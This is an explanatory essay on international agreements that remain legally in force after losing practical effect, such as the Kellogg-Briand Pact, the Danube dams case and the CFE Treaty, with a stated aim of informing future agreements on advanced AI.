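# International agreements that stay in force after their substance has gone, and what they imply for agreements on advanced AI

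## What does it mean for an agreement to be in force but empty?

An international agreement is *in force* when it legally binds the states that have consented to it, and it stays in force whether or not they comply. Its *substance* consists of what it does in practice: the limits that restrain states, the information they exchange, the inspections they allow and the disputes they settle under it. An *empty agreement* is still in force, but either its most important parties no longer perform its main obligations or its obligations no longer constrain anyone. *Erosion* is the gradual loss of substance while the legal status stays the same. Both matter for proposals to limit advanced AI by treaty, because such a treaty could legally bind every major AI power but change little about what their laboratories do.

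The Kellogg-Briand Pact shows how far a treaty's legal status can differ from how states behave. On 27 August 1928 fifteen states met in Paris, renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and agreed to settle all their disputes peacefully. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War*, Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, had proposed a promise between France and the United States alone, which would have kept the Americans from interfering if France went to war with Germany again. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, recognised this and invited every country to join, which made the promise too general to constrain anyone. Most US senators understood that the treaty would not change how states behaved, and on the day they approved it they also voted to fund fifteen new warships.

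Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935, yet in April 1937 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that his government still considered itself "fully bound" by the Pact. When a member asked how many signatories had failed to carry out their obligations, Eden replied that fortunately he had to answer only for his own government (Hansard 1937). A later minister reported that none of the fifteen original signatories or the forty-eight states that joined later had withdrawn, though some of the later members had ceased to exist as states (Hansard 1960). All but one of the original signatories and all but six of the later members had taken part in hostilities. Not all of these states had violated the Pact, which did not restrict self-defence. Poland and Belgium, for example, fought because other states invaded them. But even a world war among the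 Pact's members led none of them to withdraw.

The Pact is still in force. Croatia joined it as late as 1994, and in January 2026 *When War Slowly Loses Its Legitimacy* (Power, 2026) described it as remaining in effect. Matthew Waxman, a specialist in international law, suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Mailbag* that it survived because states may have had nothing to gain by renouncing it, even if it had proved useless.

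### The stages of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980, sets out the rules on how treaties begin and end. It covers written agreements between states that are "governed by international law", whether they are called pacts, protocols or conventions.

Representatives of the states negotiate, draft and adopt a treaty's text, and then the states sign it. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but for most important ones signing only starts a waiting period. During that period the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

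*Ratification* is the step by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, usually after domestic approval. In the United States, approval takes a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which GlobaLex's *An Introduction to Sources for Treaty Research* notes can be very difficult to get. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920, so the United States never joined the settlement its own president had helped to negotiate. The Senate approved the Kellogg-Briand Pact more easily, on 16 January 1929 according to the American proclamation of the treaty, *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), or on 15 January according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The proclamation records that the president ratified the pact on 17 January and that the United States deposited the formal document on 2 March. States that did not sign a treaty at first can often join later, by *accession*.

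*Entry into force* is the moment when a treaty becomes binding. The text normally sets the condition, either a number of ratifications or a list of states that must all ratify. The Pact took effect on 24 July 1929, when Japan became the last of the fifteen to deposit its ratification. The wait can be much longer. States adopted an agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 June 2023. According to the United Nations, they met its conditions only on 19 September 2025, and it was set to enter into force on 17 January 2026.

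Governments in a hurry can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers points out in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (2025) that governments provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, for nearly half a century.

The parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, and they may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to. They can amend it by agreement, but that takes effort, and states sometimes leave outdated clauses in place. Part of a treaty can therefore fall out of use while the rest continues to operate. The United Nations Charter, for example, still contains provisions that allow the victors of the Second World War to act against their former enemies without the Security Council's permission. The General Assembly called these clauses obsolete in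 1995, but no amendment followed. *The Significance of The Enemy States Clause for Germany*, an opinion piece by von der Schulenburg (2026), argues that their legal position remains unclear, though the German government disagrees.

*Suspension* means that states stop performing a treaty but remain parties to it. The Vienna Convention allows this where the treaty's text permits it or all the parties consent. It also allows suspension, under certain conditions, in response to another party's *material breach*, which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Governments also announce suspensions that they have no legal right to make. *Withdrawal* is one state's formal exit, usually after a notice period. *Termination* ends the treaty for all parties. It releases them from further performance but preserves the rights and legal situations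 they created by carrying out the treaty.

Nearly every change in a treaty's legal status depends on a formal act, such as a signature, a deposit or a notice. Klabbers calls the law of treaties highly formalist, with almost no room for considerations of substance. A government that stops performing its obligations has taken none of these formal steps, so the treaty's legal status does not change.

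### Four tests of substance

Official registers track a treaty's legal status rather than its performance. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2024) marks terminated treaties with an asterisk but has no symbol for unperformed ones. The US State Department's list, *Treaties in Force*, includes an agreement unless it has expired or the parties have repudiated, replaced or otherwise terminated it, according to Lehman and Phelps in a work also titled *Treaties in Force*. The Government of Canada's official record of the Pact, *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War*, gives the dates of signature, ratification and entry into force. To find out whether a treaty still has any effect, a reader has to look at the parties' conduct, and four questions cover most of the relevant evidence.

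The most important test is whether the agreement's limits still constrain states, meaning that a state would do more without them. This test is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a government dismantles equipment or drops a plan so that it stays within a limit, that is good evidence that the limit constrains it. Compliance alone is weak evidence, since a state may not want to exceed the limit anyway.

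An agreement may be empty if the parties have stopped exchanging information. Many treaties require regular declarations, for example of how many weapons a state holds and where. The other parties know at once when a declaration is missing, but may take longer to discover that one is false.

An outsider can check whether inspections still take place by comparing the number of visits in a year with the number the treaty allows. It also helps to know whether inspectors reach the sites that matter.

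One test of whether an agreement still has substance is whether the body that settles its disputes works. A court or commission may exist in law but have no members, or it may issue rulings that the losing side ignores. It works only if it can take a case and decide it, and the parties then act on its decision.

The tests can only be applied to what a particular treaty set up, and the Pact set up very little. On the day it took effect, the British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told Parliament that it had created "no special machinery" for reminding states of their obligations (Hansard, 1929). It had no declarations, no inspectors and no court, so three of the four tests cannot be applied to it. States could uphold it only through diplomatic pressure. The United States and France, with British support, invoked it that year when China and the Soviet Union came close to war over a railway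 in Manchuria. Infoplease's encyclopedia entry, *Kellogg-Briand Pact*, credits this with some success, but also describes how undeclared wars made the treaty meaningless.

Legal status and substance can combine in four ways:

| | Substance present | Substance absent |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | The Vienna Convention: in force since 1980, and courts and governments still argue about treaties by its rules | The Kellogg-Briand Pact: in force since 1929, with no machinery and little effect on its parties' decisions about war |
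| **Not in force** | GATT: never formally in force, yet its members applied it for nearly half a century | The Treaty of Versailles, for the United States: the Senate rejected it twice |

GATT is an imperfect example because its members were under more than a moral duty. Guidelines that the UN's International Law Commission has since adopted treat a provisionally applied treaty, as GATT was, as binding as any other. The 1996 nuclear test ban is a clearer example, since it has never entered into force and most states have observed it anyway.

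Some scholars would also object to the Pact's place in the table. *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2025) argues that the Pact began the process of outlawing war and that the UN Charter completed it in 1945. Wars of conquest, once common, have since become rare, and no UN member has disappeared through conquest. The paper adds that compliance alone is a poor measure of a law's effect, because even states that break the ban usually feel obliged to claim self-defence, which suggests that the rule still shapes what they do.

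This is a serious argument, but most of its evidence comes from after 1945, when the Charter was also in force. Hathaway and Patrick accept that nuclear weapons and trade also restrained the great powers. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, Oona Hathaway concedes that the Pact "obviously didn't succeed" in its own time. It seems that the rule against war gained substance through the Charter, while the Pact itself stayed empty. Whether the rule is now losing that substance is disputed. The University of Notre Dame's *The law against war ‘appears to be dead’* describes an article by the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell, who points to breaches from the invasion of Iraq in 2003 to that of Ukraine in 2022. She still holds that the prohibition remains law, because she thinks no amount of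 state conduct can repeal it.

### What an empty agreement is not

People use "dead letter" for several things, including terminated treaties and agreements that are in force but empty. A terminated treaty has no obligations left to perform, so a state that ignores it breaks no promise. An empty agreement still binds its parties, so they can accuse each other of breach or return to performance without negotiating a new text.

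A *political commitment* is a promise between governments that they did not intend to be legally binding. It falls outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty and is never in force, so it cannot become empty in the sense used here, though governments can break it. Similarly, UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations on most matters, but Hathaway and Patrick think they can still help states coordinate.

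A *shallow agreement* is harder to distinguish from one that has become empty. It required little beyond what its parties would have done anyway, so it had little substance to lose. From outside, the two can look the same, because in both cases the parties comply and the limits don't constrain them. The difference is that the empty agreement once required its parties to change their behavior substantially. Suppose that two states agree to hold no more than 500 missiles each. If each had 300 and wanted no more, the agreement was shallow from the first day. If each had 900 and destroyed 400 to comply, the agreement had substance that it could later lose.

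The Pact does not fit neatly into these categories. Its text required states to give up war, an enormous change, so it was not shallow on paper. But many of the people who approved it expected it to change nothing, and there was never much practice under it to erode. It is therefore a clear example of legal form without effect, but it is less useful for understanding how a working treaty declines.

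### Three patterns of emptiness

A working treaty can lose its substance. Suppose the two states with 900 missiles exchange lists of their missiles every six months and admit each other's inspectors.

In one pattern, *one side stops*. The first state sends no more lists, turns inspectors away and perhaps builds beyond 500, while the second keeps complying. Something like this happened to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe after Russia stopped implementing it in 2007. The agreement keeps some substance, since it still restrains the second state and gives it grounds to complain, but it no longer restrains the state that most needed restraining.

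In another pattern, *all sides stop*. The second state responds by ending its own lists and inspections. This may be legal, because if one party to a two-party treaty materially breaches it, the other is entitled to suspend performance. Neither state withdraws, and both may stay below 500 missiles for a time to save money, but they can no longer check each other.

In the remaining pattern, *everyone complies with limits that no longer matter*. Both states keep to 500 missiles, the lists arrive on time and the inspectors make their visits, but both armed forces have moved their money into drones, which the treaty does not mention. Neither state has committed a breach, and there is no obvious moment at which the treaty failed. The treaty passes three of the four tests and fails only the test of whether its limits still constrain the parties. A treaty that limits a particular technology can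 become empty in this way whenever the technology changes faster than the parties can agree on an amendment.

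## Why does the law keep an agreement alive when nobody performs it?

In each of these patterns the treaty stays in force because conduct alone almost never ends a treaty legally. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 42 allows a state to terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty only in the ways that the treaty itself or the Convention provides. Those ways are few and do not include long non-performance.

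### The ways out

Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty on the terms written into it, and allows the parties to end any treaty at any time if all of them consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from withdrawing unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

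Articles 57 and 58 take much the same approach to suspension. A treaty may be suspended under its own terms or if all the parties consent. Some of the parties to a larger treaty may also suspend it temporarily among themselves if the treaty doesn't prohibit this and they respect the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose. These rules don't help a state that wants to suspend a treaty alone. Russia and India both needed some other legal ground, Russia when it suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and India when it placed its treaty with Pakistan on the Indus rivers "in abeyance".

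Treaties survive some events that might seem to end them. A treaty that needed forty ratifications to enter into force does not end just because withdrawals leave it with thirty parties. Two states that break off diplomatic relations are still bound by the treaties between them, except where a treaty cannot operate without those relations.

### Why a breach does not end a treaty

Article 60 deals with material breach. Take again the two states that agreed to hold no more than 500 missiles each, and suppose the first builds 700. The second may invoke the breach as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. It may instead keep the treaty and demand that the first return to 500. Until the second state decides, both are still bound, and the first state's breach gives it no right to leave.

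Treaties with many parties are harder to end. If one party commits a material breach, the others can terminate the treaty only by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Under some treaties, one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and any of them may then suspend its own performance towards everyone. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state cannot disarm towards some of its neighbours and stay armed towards the rest.

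Under Article 45, a state can also lose its right to act on a breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty remains in force, or behaves in a way that amounts to accepting this. A government that tolerates a breach for years in the hope of saving a treaty may therefore lose the right to end the treaty over that breach.

Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a *fundamental change of circumstances*, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use this ground to leave a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change. If both missile states have moved their money into drones, the plea would probably fail, because although the drones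 have made the limit less useful, keeping to 500 missiles is no more demanding than before.

Even a state with a good ground must, under Article 65, notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no one objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start a conciliation procedure.

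The Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, so it does not apply directly to the Kellogg-Briand Pact. According to *The Temporal Application of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Rosenne, 1970), delegates added this limit near the end of the drafting conference, partly to encourage more states to ratify. The Swedish delegate pointed out that most of the Convention merely expressed rules of *customary international law*, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and regard as legally required. Those rules apply to older treaties too.

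### The dams on the Danube

In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied the rules on breach and changed circumstances to a 1977 treaty. The case is especially useful here because both parties had broken the treaty and one had declared it terminated.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would send water down a bypass canal to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia. A second dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would have a 158-megawatt power station. The two states would share the costs and control of what the treaty called "a single and indivisible operational system of works".

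The Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 after intense criticism of the project at home, stopped work at Dunakiliti in July, and abandoned Nagymaros in October. According to the International Court of Justice's press release, *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary said it acted because of grave risks to its environment and to Budapest's water supply, but Slovakia denied those risks.

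Czechoslovakia could have invoked Hungary's breach to end the treaty, but, as the judges observed, that would not have brought the project any nearer to completion. It had completed the canal and almost finished Gabčíkovo, so it kept demanding that Hungary resume work. When the talks stalled, it turned to Variant C, a substitute dam about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti and entirely under its own control. Work began in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, effective six days later. That October Czechoslovakia closed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal before returning it to the main riverbed. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, and Slovakia and Hungary took it to the Court together.

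The judges found that both sides had acted unlawfully. They held that Hungary had no right to suspend and abandon its works (fourteen votes to one), and that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build Variant C (nine to six) but not to put it into operation (ten to five). Slovakia argued that the diversion could count as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrong. The Court rejected this because taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

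Hungary offered several reasons why the treaty had ended, and the Court rejected all of them. The treaty had no termination clause and set up a long-term joint investment, so Hungary had to rely on the Convention's limited grounds for termination.

Hungary argued that it had acted out of necessity. The judges answered that necessity can excuse a failure to perform a treaty but cannot terminate it. The treaty may be "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to perform it revives as soon as the emergency ends.

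Hungary also claimed that the treaty had become impossible to perform because the joint project no longer existed. The Court replied that the treaty allowed the parties to adjust the project to environmental needs at any time, and that the joint project had failed mainly because Hungary had not built its share. Article 61 bars a state from claiming impossibility when its own breach caused it.

The argument from changed circumstances seemed stronger, because communist rule had ended in both countries since the 1977 treaty, the project looked less profitable and scientists knew more about the environmental damage it might do. The Court accepted that politics had played a part in the treaty's conclusion, but the treaty was about energy, flood control and shipping, and the judges did not think the old political system had been an essential basis for consenting to it. They doubted that profits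 had fallen far enough to transform the obligations. The environmental discoveries were not completely unforeseen either, because the treaty had provisions for taking them into account.

Finally, Hungary argued that Variant C was a material breach. The Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992, not when it built the works, so Hungary's notice five months earlier was premature. The Court added that an earlier diversion would not have changed the outcome, because Hungary's own wrongful conduct had led to Variant C and prejudiced its right to terminate.

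Hungary's remaining argument, the one that matters most for empty agreements, was that a treaty between two states cannot survive if both have repudiated it. The Court disagreed, saying that ending a treaty because both sides had failed to comply would set a precedent "with disturbing implications", particularly when they had carried out much of the treaty at great cost. The parties could have ended it by mutual consent, but Czechoslovakia had always resisted termination. The judges held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

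The Court ordered Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith, taking account of what they had already built, and to achieve the treaty's objectives by whatever means they could agree on. Unless they agreed otherwise, they had to run the dam on Slovak territory jointly and compensate each other for the damage each had caused.

Hungary and Slovakia were still negotiating more than a quarter of a century later. In June 2025 the Slovak environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, said that a settlement was almost ready and would require a change to the treaty, according to TASR's *Taraba*. The following month the Hungarian energy minister confirmed that Hungary would not build Nagymaros, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP, Hungarian energy minister confirms* (2025). XpatLoop's *Decades-Long Danube Dispute* (2025) reported that Hungary also wanted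 more water and a third of Gabčíkovo's electricity at favourable prices. A small Slovak opposition party called for an end to the talks, claiming that the draft would give Hungary electricity at cost price for decades, according to Portfolio's *Another turn of the tide for the Bős-Nagymaros hydropower plant?* (2025).

It is unclear whether the two governments ever signed the deal. Péter Magyar, elected Hungary's new leader in April 2026, used his first phone call with the Slovak prime minister to protest about a different matter, the treatment of Slovakia's Hungarian minority (Reuters' *Minority rights resurface in Slovak-Hungarian relations after Magyar's win* (2026)). The two countries still cooperate in practice. In August 2026, during a severe drought, STVR's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary* reported that Slovakia would keep sending Hungary the agreed volume of water.

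Little remains of the 1977 treaty's plan for joint dams. Hungary never built its main works, and Slovakia operates Gabčíkovo without the shared control that the treaty required. But the treaty still matters in the negotiations. If the Court had accepted Hungary's notice of termination, Slovakia could not have demanded performance, and Hungary would have had a weaker claim to a share of the electricity. Because the treaty remains in force, each side needs the other's consent to replace it.

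### Can a treaty die of disuse?

*Desuetude* is the disputed idea that a treaty can lapse through long disuse that its parties accept. The treaty's age alone is not enough. In *La désuétude en droit international public*, the international lawyer Robert Kolb (2007) explains that the usual definitions require the parties to leave the treaty unapplied for a long time and to come to share the view that this is lawful.

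The Convention does not include desuetude, or long disuse, among the ways a treaty can end. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the text, left it out because it saw disuse as a form of consent. If two states behave for decades as if a treaty did not exist, one can infer that they have tacitly agreed to end it, and Article 54 already allows them to end it by agreement. But Article 54 also requires the parties to consult the other contracting states, and Kolb mentions an objection by another jurist, G. Perrin, that this requirement is hard to reconcile with silent consent.

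Kolb thinks tacit agreement is often a fiction, because in most cases nobody decided to end the treaty and a judge attributes that decision to the parties afterwards. He prefers to treat desuetude as a kind of custom that gradually displaces the treaty. He accepts that the choice of theory makes little practical difference, because either way a judge has to look at what the parties did and ask how each could reasonably have understood the other.

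Disuse can be hard to interpret. A rule may go unused because no occasion for it has arisen, or a state may choose not to rely on a right for political reasons without giving it up. Some rights have an effect without being exercised, as when the threat of a veto persuades other states to compromise. A state's failure to use an exit clause is also ambiguous. In 1987 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that a treaty between the two countries was still in force, partly because Iran could easily have denounced it but had not. But Kolb points out that a government might not bother to denounce a treaty it already considers dead.

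He found only one court decision that clearly applied desuetude and explained why. In 1973 Austria's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a 1930 economic treaty between Austria and Germany still affected land sales to foreigners. After the Second World War, Austria had left the treaty off a list of those still in force with Germany, and its officials had ignored it without German protest. Germany had omitted it from its own list of current treaties and from a European review of trade agreements. The court concluded that the treaty had lapsed. Neither government had announced this, but both had consistently acted as if the treaty was gone.

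The International Court of Justice has three times left open whether the General Act of 1928, a treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, had fallen into desuetude. Australia and New Zealand relied on the Act when they sued France over nuclear tests in the Pacific. France replied that the Act had fallen into desuetude, so it could not give the Court power to hear the case. The Court disposed of the *Nuclear Tests* cases in 1974 without deciding the point, although four dissenting judges discussed desuetude in a joint opinion and treated it as a question of the parties' consent. Turkey made the same argument in a dispute with Greece over the Aegean Sea, and the Court again left it open in 1978. In 2000, in a case that Pakistan had brought against India, the Court avoided the question by finding that India had in any event denounced the Act.

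Kolb thinks France and Turkey were wrong. States had sometimes neglected the Act and sometimes acted as though it was still in force, and such a mixed record does not show that they had agreed to abandon it. His reading of the evidence seems right. But because the Court stayed silent, states could not be sure for decades whether a treaty that might bring them before a court was still in force.

Desuetude is especially hard to establish when a treaty forbids something. States can stop using an extradition treaty by making no requests under it, but they can depart from a ban only by violating it. If other states protest, they show that they still regard the ban as law. Kolb rejects claims that constant violations have made the UN Charter's ban on force obsolete, because UN bodies and other governments condemned the great majority of unlawful uses of force. He also denies that the Kellogg-Briand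 Pact fell into desuetude, partly because the Nuremberg prosecutors relied on it when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war.

### Should the rule be so strict?

The best argument for the strict rule is that a state should not be able to free itself from a treaty by breaking it. If a state could end the treaty by exceeding the limit of 500 missiles, the limit would bind it only as long as it wanted to comply. The other state would also lose its right to demand a return to the limit just when it most needed that right. The International Court of Justice relied on a similar principle when it refused to let Hungary benefit from a situation that Hungary had helped to create.

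The strict rule also lets the parties resume performance if an emergency passes or a new government takes office. Certainty is another reason for the rule. Kolb notes that there is no sensible way to decide whether a treaty becomes too old after fifty years or two hundred, and that some very old ones, such as boundary treaties, are still useful.

The argument that a state should not escape a treaty by breaking it is weaker when both sides have broken it, because ending the treaty would not reward one side at an innocent party's expense. In the Danube case, the Court could also point out that the parties had already spent heavily on the works and that Czechoslovakia had never accepted that the treaty was over. The case for keeping a treaty in force would be much weaker if it cost little to carry out and no government still defended it, though the Court did not say what would happen to such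 a treaty.

The argument against making agreements hard to end is that the law then keeps affirming rules that states don't follow. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, makes this argument about the laws of war in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*. For example, a 1907 Hague convention requires neutral states to intern belligerent troops who enter their territory. Few have ever done so, and belligerent troops now routinely pass through neutral countries. The 1949 Geneva Conventions relied on "protecting powers", neutral states that would supervise how belligerents applied the rules, but belligerents have reportedly used them in only five conflicts. Both rules remain in force. Watts argues that soldiers may strain or even die trying to observe unrealistic rules, and that states should repeal obsolete rules as carefully as they make new ones.

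Watts's examples show a real problem, but they do not prove that disuse should end a rule automatically. He says himself that many violations result from negligence, or from a calculation that breaking a rule on one occasion serves the state better than obeying it. Neither shows that a government thinks the rule has ended. If repeated violations were enough to repeal a rule, a state that wanted to escape it would have a reason to violate it more often. It seems better to require evidence that the other parties have accepted the disuse, as the Austrian court did, even though this leaves some disused rules in force.

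States could remove those rules, since Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty whenever they all agree. Watts gives some reasons why they seldom do. Large treaty conferences are very hard to convene, and governments rarely meet just to repeal something. They may not want to reopen a bargain that took years to reach. Almost nobody campaigns to abolish an old rule that armies already ignore, whereas humanitarian groups do campaign for new protections in war.

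## How does a dispute over something else empty an agreement?

Governments sometimes refuse to ratify or carry out one agreement until a different dispute is resolved. This practice, called *linkage*, helped to empty the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty). Its parties got rid of tens of thousands of weapons, and in 1999 they adopted an updated version of the treaty. NATO states then refused to ratify the update until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia has since left the treaty and nearly every other party has suspended it, but the remaining parties have not terminated it.

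### Equal ceilings for two blocs

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. They wanted to stop either side from massing enough forces for a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union had a large advantage in the weapons needed for one. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, each alliance accepted the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Each alliance divided its allowance among its members. Separate limits on ground weapons applied in the centre of Europe and on the *flanks*, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area.

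The treaty had a great deal of substance. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives estimates of 50,000 to more than 70,000 weapons removed, depending on the period counted. The parties also exchanged detailed data every year and had carried out some 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008.

But the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved before the treaty entered into force in November 1992. Eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance, and the flank limits now restricted where Russia could station weapons inside its own borders. In 1996 the parties shrank the flank area, but Russia then exceeded even the relaxed limits. That December NATO decided to open membership talks with countries including former Warsaw Pact states. The treaty still counted those states as part of the eastern bloc, so it needed a more thorough revision.

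### An update with a condition attached

The parties adopted the revision, the Adapted CFE Treaty, at a summit in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced the ceilings for blocs with ceilings for each country and its territory, and it allowed other European states to join. A government that wanted to station weapons in another country would need that country's consent or a UN Security Council resolution. All thirty parties had to ratify the new version before it could enter into force.

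At the same summit, Russia made a political commitment, separate from the treaty, to withdraw its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the adapted treaty between 2000 and 2004, though Ukraine never deposited its ratification. The NATO members refused to ratify until Russia had kept its promise.

NATO's position had some logic. Russia had made the promise as part of the Istanbul package, and the adapted treaty required foreign forces to have the host country's consent. If NATO had ratified while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova against those governments' wishes, it would have accepted a rule that Russia was already ignoring.

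Russia saw the condition as an excuse for delay. It announced in 2002 that it had met the adapted treaty's weapons limits. NATO agreed, but its members still would not ratify it. Meanwhile Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO without any CFE limits, because new countries could not join the original treaty and the adapted one was not in force. Russia later accused NATO members of breaking their own Istanbul promise to speed up ratification.

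Russia took some steps towards meeting NATO's demand. It reduced its munitions stocks in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in March 2006. But troops remained a problem in the breakaway regions of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Trans-Dniester. Nobody could resolve that problem without addressing the status of those regions, and a treaty about tanks and artillery had no means of addressing it.

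### From suspension to withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called an emergency conference and made six demands, including lower weapons totals for NATO and the entry into force of the adapted treaty. None won full support. In July President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped sending detailed data and notifications and ended inspections. It offered to keep sending overall totals as a sign of goodwill, and said it planned no build-up but would no longer regard the limits as binding.

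The loss was mostly of information, because by then the overall ceilings no longer constrained either side much. In January 2007 NATO's members held 61,281 of the 101,697 weapons their combined national limits allowed, about 60 per cent. Russia held 23,266 of its 28,216, about 82 per cent. The flank limits still restricted Russia, which was one reason it disliked them.

Russia argued that since it was free to withdraw from the treaty, it also had the lesser right to suspend it. The Dutch government's treaty database records objections from six parties in its entry *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Four of them pointed out that the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia's argument also leaves out an advantage that suspension has over withdrawal. By remaining a party, Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed compliance, and the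 NATO members continued to meet their treaty obligations towards it for almost four more years.

The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 stopped work on bringing the adapted treaty into force. The Obama administration started new talks in 2010, but these stalled in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia would not accept the principle of host-country consent or resume compliance with the original treaty.

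On 22 November 2011 the United States and the United Kingdom announced that they would no longer send Russia data and notifications or accept its inspections. Other NATO members did the same, as did Moldova in December. They all continued to apply the treaty with the other parties and to respect its numerical limits. The British government said it hoped this would encourage Russia to return to its obligations. Russia instead left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, after annexing Crimea.

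Ukraine stopped implementing the CFE Treaty when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russia also suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023. The next month, Poland stopped applying the CFE Treaty to Belarus because Belarus supported the invasion, and that October Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic. Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023. It complained about weapons transfers and NATO's expansion as well as the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and called Finland's entry into the alliance "the last straw".

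Russia also claimed in its notice that expansion had repeatedly taken NATO over the limits for one bloc. The totals for 2007 don't support this, because the alliance's CFE members held far fewer than the 78,800 weapons allowed to each original bloc. But NATO could still have exceeded a limit for a particular zone or type of weapon.

Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". The American suspension took effect in December 2023 and the German one in April 2024, and Spain did not give notice until July 2024.

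### Who is still a party?

The Dutch government's treaty database lists only Russia as having withdrawn from the treaty. The other twenty-nine states are still parties, but by August 2026 twenty-six of them had given notice that they were suspending it, most recently Kazakhstan in December 2025. The record shows no suspension by Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine, although Ukraine no longer carries out the treaty. Some NATO members planned to keep applying parts of it with friendly countries and to hold inspections outside it so that their inspectors would keep their skills, but little else seems to be left.

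Most of the suspending governments relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, the ground the International Court of Justice rejected when Hungary invoked it in the Danube case. The NATO states had a better argument than Hungary because the treaty's main purpose was a balance of forces with Russia, and they had not caused the invasion or Russia's exit. Spain wrote that Russia's withdrawal "empties the obligations" of a treaty built on reciprocity. The record contains no objection to any NATO member's suspension.

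France, Italy and the United States wrote that they had suspended the treaty, rather than withdrawn from it, so that they could resume it later. Suspension also gave them most of the practical benefits of leaving. They could move forces more freely near Ukraine, and they no longer had to share information about deployments with countries close to Russia.

### How the damage spreads

Linkage can empty a treaty by delaying an update it needs. Suppose the two states with the limit of 500 missiles negotiate an update to cover their new drones, and one refuses to ratify it until the other settles a border dispute with a neighbour. The old treaty stays in force while they argue, but it becomes less useful each year because it doesn't cover the drones.

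The state that wants the update has less reason to carry out the old treaty. It stops providing lists and taking part in inspections, partly to press the other state to ratify the update. The other state doesn't want to give information without getting any back, so it stops providing lists too. But it doesn't want to destroy the treaty, so it keeps to the limit, which requires it to give up little.

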